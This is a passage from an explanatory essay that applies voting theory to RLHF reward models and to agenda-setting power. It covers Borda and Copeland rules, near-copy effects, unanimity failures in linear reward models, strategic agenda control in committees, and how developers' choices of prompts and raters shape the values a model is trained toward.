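In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good but differed in how much they cared. In the trolley problems and the chatbot data, many people wanted opposite things. For chatbot answers, some people were worse off than under random choice whether the researchers maximised total welfare, used standard RLHF or let a randomly drawn person decide. Welfare floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Most of this loss came from a small number of people whose floors constrained the choice, and everyone else would have been better off if those people had been left out of the data.

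None of the four datasets contained the worst case for random choice, in which a few intense preferences oppose many mild ones. This is mildly reassuring about the size of the problem, but people answering routine comparisons may have had little chance to express an intense preference.

The method still has to put people on a common scale, and it takes that scale from the Bradley–Terry formula. People whose choices follow the features closely get larger weights than people who waver, so they have more influence on the total. A person may waver because they care little, but also because they find the question hard or because the 15 features leave out what matters to them.

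## What a reward model does with disagreement

Standard RLHF fits scores to everybody's pooled choices, without measuring how much people gain or lose. The fitting follows a voting rule that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda described in the 18th century. This rule differs from the series of majority votes assumed in the case against a stable target.

### Why the scores follow Borda's rule

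Developers fit a reward model by minimising the *Bradley–Terry loss*. Each time a rater chooses answer y over answer z, the loss grows by

log(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

This is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if y is two points ahead and 2.13 if y is two points behind.

Suppose developers have unlimited comparisons, spread equally across all pairs of answers, and can give each answer any score. Let p(y, z) be the share of raters who choose answer y over answer z, and let s(y, z) be the share that the scores predict.

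1. Raising y's score slightly changes the loss from the pair y and z in proportion to s(y, z) − p(y, z). The loss falls if the scores understate y's support against z, and rises if they overstate it.
2. At the minimum, no small change in y's score lowers the loss, so these differences cancel across all of y's rivals. The average predicted share then equals the average actual share, which is y's *Borda score*.
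3. All answers face the same set of rivals, if a comparison of an answer with itself counts as a tie. A higher score therefore always means a higher average predicted share, so the scores rank the answers in order of their Borda scores.

Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the equivalence for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. If one answer wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite, so they added a small penalty on large scores. The loss then has exactly one minimum, and the ranking still follows the Borda scores.

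Some answer therefore always has the highest score, even if it is tied with others, as P, Q and R are when the majority preferences among Ana, Ben and Chloe form a cycle.

### A majority's favourite can lose

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins 7 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model gives red the highest score, although a majority likes blue best.

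These preferences are single-peaked when the colours are ordered blue, red, green. Blue is the median favourite and would win every majority vote, so a reward model can miss the stable point even in one dimension. The result also depends on including green, which everyone likes less than red. Without green, blue beats red by three to two.

Borda's rule favours answers that do fairly well against many rivals. Halpern and colleagues note that this helps compromises and hurts polarising answers, and that critics say it rewards bland answers.

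A reward model also doesn't account for how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-application chatbot whose users are mostly well-off students. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot offer that information less often. Most users gain slightly, while the low-income students lose advice they badly need. More data of the same kind would not solve this. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that even with two raters, two answers and unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover the raters' average utility from their pooled choices.

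Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the ranges showed where the two criteria conflicted. Penalising answers with wide ranges made the preference model much less likely to favour answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

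### How the compared answers change the result

An answer's Borda score depends on which rivals it faces. Suppose raters see Q in half of the draws, and P and R in a quarter each. P's average rises to 54%, because P beats Q, while Q stays at 50% and R falls to 46%. Showing R more often would favour Q, and showing P more often would favour R. Any of the three can therefore come out on top without anyone's preferences changing. Which answers raters compare also affects people's average welfare. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) find that RLHF does nearly as well as possible when the compared answers match the model's own outputs before RLHF, and worse when they do not.

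Near-copies have a similar effect. P is at (0, 2), so a copy at (−0.1, 2) refuses slightly less. The copy is farther than P from all three people, but for Ana the difference is only 2.0025 versus 2. The table counts how many individual comparisons each option wins, with and without the copy.

| | P | Q | R | Copy of P | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | Three-way tie |
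| Everyone notices that the copy is worse | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | P |
| Nobody can tell the copy from P | 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | R |

If everyone notices that the copy is slightly worse, P gains three wins over it and comes first. A slightly worse copy of Q or R would instead put the copied option first. If nobody notices the difference, choices between P and its copy split evenly, and R wins because it beats both versions of P. The top answer can therefore depend on whether raters notice a difference that hardly matters to them.

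The next stage of training can magnify such an accident. In the case where everyone notices, the fitted scores are 0.53 for P, 0.17 for R, −0.17 for Q and −0.53 for the copy. If the model starts out giving all four answers equally often and β is 0.1, it ends up giving P 97% of the time.

### Reweighting near-copies

Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard training has this weakness in general. They call a method robust if any new answer close enough to an existing one receives nearly the same score and leaves the other scores nearly unchanged. Standard training fails this test when the copy that nobody can tell from P is added, because R then scores about a third of a point above Q, though the two were level before. The gap arises because R's win over P and Q's loss to P now each count twice, and moving the copy still closer to P does not shrink it.

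Their remedy gives each answer a weight equal to the share of the answer space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In one example, the space is a unit square, and answers at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third answer is added, the copy has a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. Their combined weight of 0.42 is close to the 0.375 the original had alone, so the copy adds little influence.

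The researchers tested this on descriptions of Paris written by a language model, which also played raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, romance had the highest average score on the original data, but art had the highest once the researchers added near-copies. With the weights, adding near-copies hardly changed the averages. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how often, and the researchers say that ordinary descriptions of Paris might be more evenly balanced.

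The guarantee assumes that raters' choices change gradually as answers change, so raters split almost evenly between near-identical answers. If all three people always noticed which copy of P was worse, P would keep an advantage even after reweighting. The theory also assumes plenty of comparisons for every pair of answers, but in practice an answer may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first.

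More fundamentally, the designer still has to decide how to turn text into points, how to measure distance and what counts as the whole space, and these decisions can change which option wins. If the space of possible behaviours is the triangle with Ana, Ben and Chloe at its corners, Q is the nearest option for 41% of the space, and P wins with a weighted average of 52%. If the space is instead the full rectangle, with refusal from 0 to 8 and bluntness from 0 to 6, it includes many behaviours that combine frequent refusal with bluntness. R's weight then rises from 29% to 46%, which helps Q because Q beats R, and Q wins with 55%. The reweighting makes the result less sensitive to accidental duplicates, but it also makes the result depend on the designer's decisions about the space.

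### People as directions

So far, we have been able to set each answer's score independently. A real reward model must also score answers that nobody has rated, so it computes scores from an answer's features. In the simplest version, the *linear model*, the score is a weighted sum of the features, like people's utilities at the end of the previous section. Each person's preferences can then be represented by their weights, which define a direction in the space of features. *Linear social choice* is the study of how to combine such preferences, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that alignment is an instance of it whenever people's utilities are linear in the features.

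A reward model that can score each answer independently always respects unanimity. If everyone prefers y to z, then anyone who prefers z to some third answer also prefers y to it. So y does at least as well as z against every rival and has the higher Borda score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the linear model can violate unanimity under the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide range of other convex losses.

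A version of their construction uses two features, detail and warmth. Two-thirds of raters value both equally. The other third dislike detail and do not care about warmth.

| | Detail | Warmth | Value to the two-thirds | Value to the one-third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority ranks the answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them in reverse. Raters split two to one on every pair, so in the best-fitting scores, B is 0.47 points above C and A is 0.47 above B. A and B differ only by one unit of detail, so detail gets a weight of 0.47. B and C differ by one unit of detail and one of warmth, but their scores also differ by 0.47, so warmth gets a weight of zero, even though two-thirds of the raters value it and nobody dislikes it.

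Ge and colleagues then add an answer that is 0.01 units less detailed than C and 0.02 units warmer. They also add near-copies of A and B, which keep the original comparisons in balance, so the weights barely change. The reward model therefore ranks the new answer below C, even though both groups prefer it. This error persists because the two answers are so alike that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, while a higher weight on warmth would worsen the fit to the larger differences.

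The mistake seems minor for that pair, but the model scores every other answer with the same weights. An answer one unit less detailed and two units warmer than C would also score lower than C, although everyone would clearly prefer the warmer answer.

A more flexible model does not necessarily help. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features. The construction needs only three raters, but for degree d it uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The paper proves a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. These are worst cases, each built to make a model of a particular size fail, so they do not show how often deployed reward models make this mistake.

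Perfect agreement among many raters is also rare. Hollender and Kraiczy consider their results more relevant to constitutional AI, where a few written principles replace the raters. A failure there could mean that one answer scores lower than another despite being more helpful and less toxic.

They explain that fitting penalizes large score gaps when raters disagree, so it reserves them for the comparisons that occur most often or involve the biggest differences. In every comparison among A, B and C in the example, the more detailed answer is at least as warm, so none trades one feature against the other. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity, even for answers outside the data, if the comparisons all have the same length and point evenly in every direction. Majorities can still lose even then. Real data will not be so regular,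 but the result gives developers a reason to check which trade-offs their comparisons leave out.

### When better features reveal a cycle

Features also determine which disagreements a reward model can represent. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show this with three answers in a two-to-one majority cycle, like P, Q and R. If the model has only one feature and it is the same for P and R, they must get equal scores, so the model predicts an even split between them even though only a third of raters choose P. Adding a feature that differs between P and R allows their scores to differ, but no set of scores can match all three splits. To predict a two-thirds majority, one score must exceed the other by 0.69. The three gaps would then add up to 2.08 around the cycle, but the gaps between any three scores must add up to zero around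 a loop.

Dong and colleagues split the reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from differences between answers that the features don't capture. The *agreement cost* comes from preferences that the features do capture but that no single set of scores can fit. As features become richer, the embedding loss falls and the agreement cost tends to rise. In experiments on artificial data and on people's preferences among jokes and types of sushi, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. The researchers conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse.

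That conclusion goes further than the theory supports. If richer features keep all the distinctions that the coarser ones made, every set of scores available before is still available, so the best fit to the population cannot get worse. In the three-answer example, it stays the same because the best scores are all equal with either one feature or two. The second feature only moves the loss from one category to the other. An intermediate optimum must therefore come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or features that do not build on one another. The decomposition is more useful as a diagnosis. A low agreement cost may mean that people's preferences are orderly, or only that the features are too coarse to reveal the cycles.

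### Counting majorities first

The voting rule changes if developers process the labels before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects collect several people's choices on a pair and keep only the majority's choice. An answer's average then depends on how many rivals it beats by majority, however narrowly, which is the *Copeland rule*. This rule puts blue first in the colour example because blue wins both of its majority contests, and it always gives the top score to a Condorcet winner if there is one.

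Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) recommend this change in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They also argue that much ordinary RLHF already agrees with majorities, because usually only one person labels each comparison. Every pair then has a clear winner in the data, as it would after a majority vote. If one answer beats all the others in these labels, the reward model gives it the highest score.

But this guarantee applies to the recorded labels, and one person's label is a poor guide to the majority. Suppose that for each pair of colours, a randomly chosen member of the five-person group labels the one they prefer. Blue beats both other colours 36% of the time, and red does 40% of the time. In the other 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle, even though the group's majorities do not. So with one label per pair, red, the Borda winner, is slightly more likely to come first than blue, the majority's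 favourite.

Majority labels also have drawbacks. A 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one, so the data no longer show how divided people were. Adding a near-copy of an option can still change the result. P, Q and R tie under the Copeland rule, but adding a copy of P that nobody can tell from the original puts R first, as it does under Borda's rule.

In the linear model, a reward model trained on majority labels follows the majorities whenever some set of weights can reproduce all of them. But Ge and colleagues prove that, in this model, any rule that uses only the majorities' choices can overrule a unanimous preference. They therefore propose a rule that also takes into account which comparisons were unanimous. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the answer with the most majority wins among those that a linear model could put there without overruling a unanimous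 preference. The resulting ranking respects every unanimous preference and follows the majorities whenever a linear model can reproduce them all. A computer can find this ranking efficiently, but developers would have to replace the loss they now minimise with a different procedure.

### Which kinds of stability a reward model has

With a fixed dataset and a penalty on large scores, there is one best set of scores for training to converge to. The scores are also fairly robust to changes in who takes part. If a thousand people judge every pair, replacing one of them changes an answer's Borda score by at most 0.1 percentage points. The scores are much more sensitive to which answers people compare.

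A reward model is not stable in the voting sense, because a majority may prefer another answer to the top-scoring one. It is also not strategy-proof, because a person can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. In the case where everyone notices the worse copy of P, P scores highest, although Ben prefers both Q and R. If Ben falsely ranks R first, Q second and P last, R beats P by 6 points to 5.

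Training may never reach a stable point if developers repeat it in rounds. Dong and colleagues analyse the case where each round starts from the latest model and raters compare that model's answers. They prove that the model can stop changing only when all the answers it still gives have the same score.

A majority cycle can return in a simple variant. Suppose each round retrains the original model, which gives P, Q and R equally often, but raters compare answers from the latest version. If that version gives Q half of the time and the others a quarter each, P gets the highest score because most raters prefer it to Q, the most common answer. With β = 0.1, the new model gives P 82% of the time. Raters then mostly compare answers with P, so R scores highest in the next round and the model gives R 98% of the time. In the round after that, the model gives Q more than 99% of the time, and then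 P becomes the most common answer again.

A majority prefers each new leader to the previous one, so training in this form resembles a series of majority votes. A stronger KL penalty stops the cycle. With β = 1, the model returns to giving each of the three answers one-third of the time and stays there.

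## How control of the agenda decides the outcome

In the retraining loop just described, the latest version of the model determines what people compare. In a committee, a person called the *agenda setter* usually decides which options come to a vote and in what order. The setter cannot impose any of them, because a majority still has to approve. How well that requirement protects the voters depends on how far ahead they look and on whether the setter must fix the proposals in advance.

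### Voters who look one vote ahead

If voters compare each proposal only with the current option and ignore later votes, an agenda setter who knows their preferences can choose a series of winning proposals that leads to any outcome the setter wants. McKelvey concluded this from the theorem on majority cycles. The three votes that moved Ana, Ben and Chloe's choice from (2,2) to (−4.1, −4.9) followed an agenda of this kind.

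*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives a smaller example that makes it easier to see what changes when voters look further ahead. It is the published version of the 2022 paper mentioned in the first section. In the example, three voters choose among four options, and the setter makes proposals but does not vote.

| | Order of preference |
|---|---|
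| Setter | w, x, y, z |
| Voter 1 | z, w, x, y |
| Voter 2 | x, y, z, w |
| Voter 3 | y, z, w, x |

Majorities prefer w to x, x to y, y to z, and z to w, which makes a cycle. Majorities also prefer z to x and y to w. The setter's favourite is w, but the group starts at z, which all three voters prefer to w. If the voters are short-sighted, the setter still gets w by proposing y, then x, then w.

### A fixed agenda and voters with foresight

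The same three proposals do not lead to w if the voters know the whole agenda and think ahead. In the last vote, w would beat x but not y or z, so accepting x in the second vote would lead to w. Because a majority prefers y to w, a group that already has y rejects x and ends with y.

The setter can do better by proposing x first and y second. If x passes, it then beats y. If x fails, y beats z. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between x and y, and x wins with the support of voters 1 and 2, even though a majority prefers z to x.

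No fixed agenda of this type can deliver w. In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, a 1981 conference paper published in 1984, Shepsle and Weingast studied how such procedures limit majority rule when everyone acts strategically. In the 1984 version, they showed that a setter with a fixed agenda can obtain only outcomes that the starting point does not cover. Here z covers w, because z beats w and also beats x, the only option that w beats.

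The setter can obtain an outcome that would not beat the starting point in a direct vote, provided that a majority prefers that outcome to an intermediate option and a majority prefers the intermediate option to the starting point. The setter proposes the desired outcome first and the intermediate option in every later round. A majority accepts the first proposal because rejecting it would lead to the intermediate option, which they like less.

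A longer chain of proposals does not help. An outcome can emerge from a fixed agenda only if it beats every other outcome that a proposal on the agenda could lead to. If the starting point covers that outcome, the starting point beats all of those other outcomes too, so voters would reject every proposal.

In a behaviour space, the setter therefore cannot move the outcome more than four yolk radii farther from the yolk's centre than the starting point was. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, starting from (2,2), the limit is 8 units, so the setter cannot reach (−4.1, −4.9). The exact range can be even narrower. In *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, Banks (1985) worked out which outcomes can survive this kind of voting and found that they may be only part of the uncovered set.

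All of this assumes an *amendment agenda*, in which each winner faces the next proposal. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* objects that real legislatures, including the US Congress, often use other types of agenda, and that a setter who can choose among them has more influence, even over strategic voters. Suppose the first proposal to pass ends the debate, and the setter lists w, then x, then y. If the group reached the last vote, y would beat z. Voters would therefore accept x in the second vote, because they prefer it to y. Since rejecting w would lead to x, and they prefer w to x, they accept w in the first vote and the setter gets it immediately.

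### Proposals chosen as the voting unfolds

Ali and colleagues study a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. This flexibility prevents the setter from making credible promises about later rounds, whereas a fixed agenda lets a setter commit to proposals that will look unattractive when the time comes.

To find the outcome, start from the last round and work backwards. The table shows where the group ends up from each current option.

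| Current option | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

With one round left, the setter proposes their favourite among the options that would pass. If the group is at z, it ends with y, because only y beats z. If the group is at y, the setter can get x, and if it is at x, they can get w.

With two rounds left and z in place, the setter proposes y. If the voters reject it, they will end with y anyway, because the setter will propose it again. If they accept it, they will end with x. A majority prefers x to y, so y passes.

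With three rounds left, the setter again proposes y. Rejecting it now leads to x, and accepting it leads to w. Voters 1 and 3 accept because they prefer w to x, so voter 1 votes to replace their favourite option with their least favourite. In the next two rounds the same two voters approve x and then w, and the group ends with an option that all three like less than the one they started with.

The setter could also skip the intermediate steps and propose w in the first round. It would pass with the same two votes, since rejecting it would still lead to x.

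Voters 1 and 3 would both gain from a binding agreement to reject every proposal, because it would preserve z. Without one, voter 3 would vote with voter 2 in the last round to replace z with y, and voter 1 knows this. Ali and colleagues leave open how much voting blocs could weaken an agenda setter.

### When the setter always wins

A choice is *manipulable* if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer to it. The example meets this condition because the setter and a majority both prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x.

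Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the setter obtains their favourite option from every starting point if and only if the choice is manipulable. If the number of options is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, one round fewer than the number of options is enough. In a continuous space, the setter can get as close to their ideal point as they like, provided voters always break the same tie in the same way. The number of rounds needed then depends on the smallest gain the setter can count on in each round.

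When the setter acts in real time, the outcome is the same whether or not passing a proposal ends the debate. That distinction gave a setter with a fixed agenda much more power.

The condition fails if majorities instead prefer x to w, x to z and w to y. There is then no option that both the setter and a majority prefer to x, and a setter who starts from z gets x, however many rounds there are. This setter would do better with a fixed agenda. If the setter could commit to proposing w first and y second, voters would accept w to avoid y. But voters know that if w failed, a setter free to choose would propose x instead of y, so they reject w and wait for x.

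### Why the number of dimensions matters

In one dimension, once the group's position is between the median voter's ideal point and the setter's, the setter can't move it any closer to their own, because that would take it farther from the median voter's. Suppose the voters' ideal points are 1, 3 and 8 and the setter's is 10. From a starting point of 0, the setter can move the group almost to 6, which is as far from the median voter's ideal point as 0 is. Further rounds of voting can't move it meaningfully closer to 10. From a starting point of 2, the setter can move the group only to about 4, so the setter can get a result closer to 10 when the median voter dislikes the starting point more. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, studied a setter in this position, who puts a single budget to a referendum.

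In two dimensions, the condition fails whenever the setter's ideal point lies outside the shape enclosed by the voters' ideal points. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe start at (2, 2) and the setter's ideal point is (−6, −6). The setter can move the group to about (2, −2) with Ana's and Ben's votes, and then to about (−2, −2) with Ana's and Chloe's. The process stops there, 5.66 units from the setter's ideal point.

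From (−2, −2), the direction to Ana's ideal point lies between the directions to Ben's and Chloe's. Any small move that suits both Ben and Chloe therefore suits Ana too, so every majority for a small move includes Ana. But Ana and the setter want to go in exactly opposite directions, so no small move can suit both the setter and a majority. A large move cannot help either, because if it brought the setter and two voters closer to their ideal points, a small step in the same direction would too. In an online appendix, Ali and colleagues show that the setter gets stuck in this way from a whole region of starting points.

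A setter who could commit to a complete plan, with a proposal for every possible result, would not face this obstacle. McKelvey's chains exist in two dimensions, and foresighted voters would follow them if they knew the setter would carry out the plan.

With three or more dimensions, the choice is almost always manipulable. In three dimensions, it is enough that no four ideal points, counting the setter's, lie in the same plane, which fails only by coincidence. The proof finds a small move from any current point that pleases both the setter and a majority:

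1. Take the plane through the current point at right angles to the direction of the setter's ideal. Small moves within this plane cost the setter almost nothing. If the ideal is 5 units away, a sideways step of 0.1 takes the group only 0.001 units farther from it.
2. Each voter has a favourite point within the plane. Because no four ideal points share a plane, at most one voter's favourite is the current point, and any line through that point contains the favourites of at most two voters.
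3. Draw a line through the current point and one voter's favourite. If there are n voters, an odd number, at least n − 2 have favourites off the line, so at least (n − 1)/2 have favourites on the same side of it. A small step to that side, angled slightly towards the voter on the line, pleases all of them and that voter as well, which makes a majority.
4. Tilt the step slightly towards the setter's ideal. The setter now gains, and if the tilt is small enough, the majority still does too.

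In two dimensions, the plane in the first step becomes a line. If the current point is the median of the voters' favourite points on that line, no other point on the line can beat it. With Ana, Ben and Chloe, this is true of every point between Ana's ideal point and the setter's.

A setter who can make no further gains in two dimensions can therefore benefit from adding a third, even one on which they already have what they want. Suppose the third axis measures the length of answers, the current length is 5, the setter wants 5, and all three voters want 0. From (−2, −2), the setter can now propose (−2.3, −2.3) with a length of 4. This brings all three voters closer to their ideals. The setter's distance from their ideal also falls, from 5.66 to 5.33 units, because the gain on the first two axes outweighs the loss on length.

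With enough rounds, the setter can also restore the length, so the group ends up as close as the setter likes to (−6, −6) with a length of 5. Ana, Ben and Chloe would all have preferred to stay at (2, 2) with the same length. Agreement among the voters does not protect them from this setter, though it does limit one with a fixed agenda. The range of outcomes that setter can reach shrinks to nothing as the voters' ideal points converge.

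### Side payments

The agenda setter can also use money to divide a majority. Ali and colleagues prove that, under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto, any choice becomes manipulable once the setter can combine it with transfers between people.

Suppose three voters hold 30 coins each, the setter has none, and a proposal needs two votes. In each of three rounds, the setter takes everything from one voter and offers the other two a small payment for their votes. Ignoring those payments, the voters' holdings fall from 30, 30 and 30 to 30, 30 and 0, then to 30, 0 and 0, and finally to nothing. Foreseeing this does not protect the voters, because if they reject the first proposal, the setter can still leave two of them with nothing in the remaining two rounds. Those two therefore lose nothing by accepting.

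If a proposal needs q votes out of n, the setter needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. Three rounds are enough for any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. With 100 voters, requiring 75 votes raises the maximum to four rounds, and requiring 90 raises it to ten. Supermajority rules therefore slow the setter down, but only a rule requiring unanimity stops the setter.

The result also predicts waste when a group is choosing public projects and can divide their costs and benefits freely. The setter can get every project approved, including those that cost more than they are worth, by keeping the benefits and charging the voters.

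### Deadlines and open-ended bargaining

The setter's power depends on everyone knowing which round is last. Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong (2011) and Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann (2014) studied bargaining with a single setter and no final round, and found nearly the opposite. In Anesi and Seidmann's version, bargaining ends only when the setter proposes the current option or a proposal fails.

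When the options are w, x, y and z, this rule means that a setter who starts from z can get only y. A group at w stays there because the setter has no reason to change it. A group at x moves to w. Voters at y therefore reject x, because they know the setter would then propose w, which a majority likes less than y. A group at z accepts y because it knows it can stop at y.

A deadline lets the setter make a credible offer. In the last round, a majority at y can accept x without fearing w, because no time remains to propose w. Without a last round, the setter cannot credibly promise to stop at x.

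Ali and colleagues prove that, with finitely many options and strict preferences, adding rounds before a known deadline never hurts the agenda setter. They also prove that, under the same conditions, a setter with no deadline never does better than in a single round. A setter may benefit from manufacturing a crisis, or from tying a proposal to a natural deadline, such as a debt ceiling. The deadline need not be known from the start, and when side payments are possible, three rounds' notice is enough under simple majority rule.

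The appropriate model depends on the decision. An annual budget has to be settled before the year begins, whereas a standing rule that the group can revisit at any time is closer to the open-ended case. *One-deviation principle and dynamic voting* (Vartiainen, 2012) also studies an open-ended process, in which majorities can keep replacing the status quo until nobody challenges it. If voters are farsighted, the possible outcomes are found by repeatedly applying a version of the uncovered set, which again suggests that open-ended voting limits what can be chosen.

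### Rival proposers, vetoes and imperfect foresight

One person can hold most of the power even when many people can make proposals. In *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo model a process in which different people make proposals in turn, and each successful proposal replaces the previous one. They found that, for some common problems of dividing benefits, the last proposer is effectively a dictator if enough people can propose, so the most important decision is who goes last.

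A veto is a stronger protection. A foresighted voter with a veto will approve a proposal only if it leads to a better final outcome than rejecting it would, so they can never end up worse off than at the starting point. If voter 1 had a veto in the four-option example, z would survive.

Ali and colleagues also assume that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. The setter needs this knowledge to find proposals that will pass, and the voters need it to predict what the setter will do next.

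The setter's power does not come from the voters' foresight. In the four-option example, short-sighted voters would accept the same three proposals, y, x and w, in the same order. A mixture of short-sighted and foresighted voters might not accept them. Ali and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on which voters lack foresight and in what way.

The example supports them. Suppose only voter 1 is short-sighted, and the others know it. Voter 1 likes z best and so rejects every proposal while z is in place. The setter then needs both of the other votes, but voter 3 likes y best and will not approve anything that leads to a different final outcome. The group keeps z until the last round, when voters 2 and 3 replace it with y. However many rounds there are, the setter ends up with an outcome two places lower in the setter's own ranking than if no voter were short-sighted.

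### Evidence from committees and legislatures

Charles Plott and Michael Levine came to the subject partly through their large flying club, which was meeting to choose the size and make-up of its fleet. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that, within a range of circumstances, control of the agenda alone appears to be enough to control a group's decision. They did not yet know how wide that range was or exactly what produced the influence.

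In legislatures, researchers can compare members who control an agenda with members who only vote on it. Berry and Fowler (2018), in *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs*, followed the same members of the US Congress as their committee positions changed, to separate the effect of a position from the qualities of the members who win it. They measured legislative effectiveness, campaign contributions and the implied value of lobbying a member. In a summary of this and an earlier paper, Berry and Fowler report that an ordinary committee seat generally has little effect on a member's influence, while chairs matter more than scholars had thought. The same pattern appears in federal spending, according to *Congressional committee membership is less important than previously thought* (LSE USAPP blog, 2016).

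Companies' donations also suggest that control of the agenda affects outcomes. Alexander Fouirnaies's *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable* uses data from 1988 to 2012 to compare contributions to state legislators before and after they became party or committee leaders. Firms valued leaders more when the leaders had formal powers. They valued the chair of the committee that regulated their business but cared little about the chairs of other committees, which suggests that they were paying for influence over particular decisions rather than for general prestige.

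These studies support the claim that agenda setters have unusual influence, but they do not test whether setters are close to being dictators. Chairs have influence beyond the right to make proposals, and donations reflect what firms expect a chair to achieve, not how far a chair can move a law from what the other members want. Feld and colleagues expected plausible agendas to produce outcomes near the centre of the space, but their argument concerns voters who look one vote ahead, and it does not show that a setter who meets all of Ali and colleagues' conditions would be constrained.

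## Who steers a model trained on many people's preferences

Unlike an agenda setter in a committee, who needs a majority for every change, an AI developer usually needs nobody's vote. The developer makes many of the decisions that shape a model before raters start work or after they finish.

### Prompts, answers and raters

The developer chooses the prompts and usually generates the answers that raters compare. The choice of answers can matter a great deal, because including near-copies of an answer can change which one scores highest, and some values that people hold seldom appear in answers produced by ordinary sampling. The effect of the prompts is harder to measure. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an account of a public exercise discussed below, acknowledges that the company's choice of prompts shaped people's feedback but doesn't estimate by how much.

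The developer also recruits, instructs and checks the raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) examined how published projects do this and found three ideas of what raters are for. Raters may *extend* the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to consider. They may supply *evidence* about facts or public opinion. Or they may have *authority* because they represent the population, like members of a legislature.

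The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, took the first view. They wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences", tested applicants for rating jobs on how often they agreed with the researchers, and used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. An applicant who disagreed with the researchers on only one kind of question would fall below the cut-off if those questions made up 30% of the test. That year, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement.

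Whether the voting results apply depends on the raters' role. If raters only extend the developer's judgement, the target is whatever the developer wants, and disagreements among raters are errors. A majority cycle is then a measurement problem. It threatens the target itself only if the raters stand in for the public. Coyne argues that a company cannot select raters for agreeing with its staff and also claim that they have independent authority. A company that tried to do both could appear to hand responsibility to the public while keeping control. Coyne's analysis draws on published descriptions of training, so it doesn't show how much a different way of choosing raters would change a model.

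A developer should also treat disagreement differently depending on what the raters are for. Keeping only the majority's choice makes sense if disagreement is rater error, but it discards the information needed to estimate how the public is divided. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, this decision determines whether blue or red comes first.

### What instructions leave to raters

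*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how much room raters have for their own judgement in two public datasets of safety comparisons, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and avoiding racism. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

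Even when the principles agreed on which answer was better, human raters chose the other one 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because the raters were not working from these 21 principles and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs.

When principles conflicted, raters' choices showed which ones they prioritized. In HH-RLHF, raters usually favored rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty over other principles, and gave lower priority to being helpful and protecting free speech. The researchers compared these priorities with those of reward models trained on the same data, and with those of language models before and after training with those reward models. The table gives the share of pairs of principles that each model ranked in the opposite order from the raters. A random ranking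 would average 50%.

| | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama before RLHF | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama after RLHF | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 20.5% | 16.1% |
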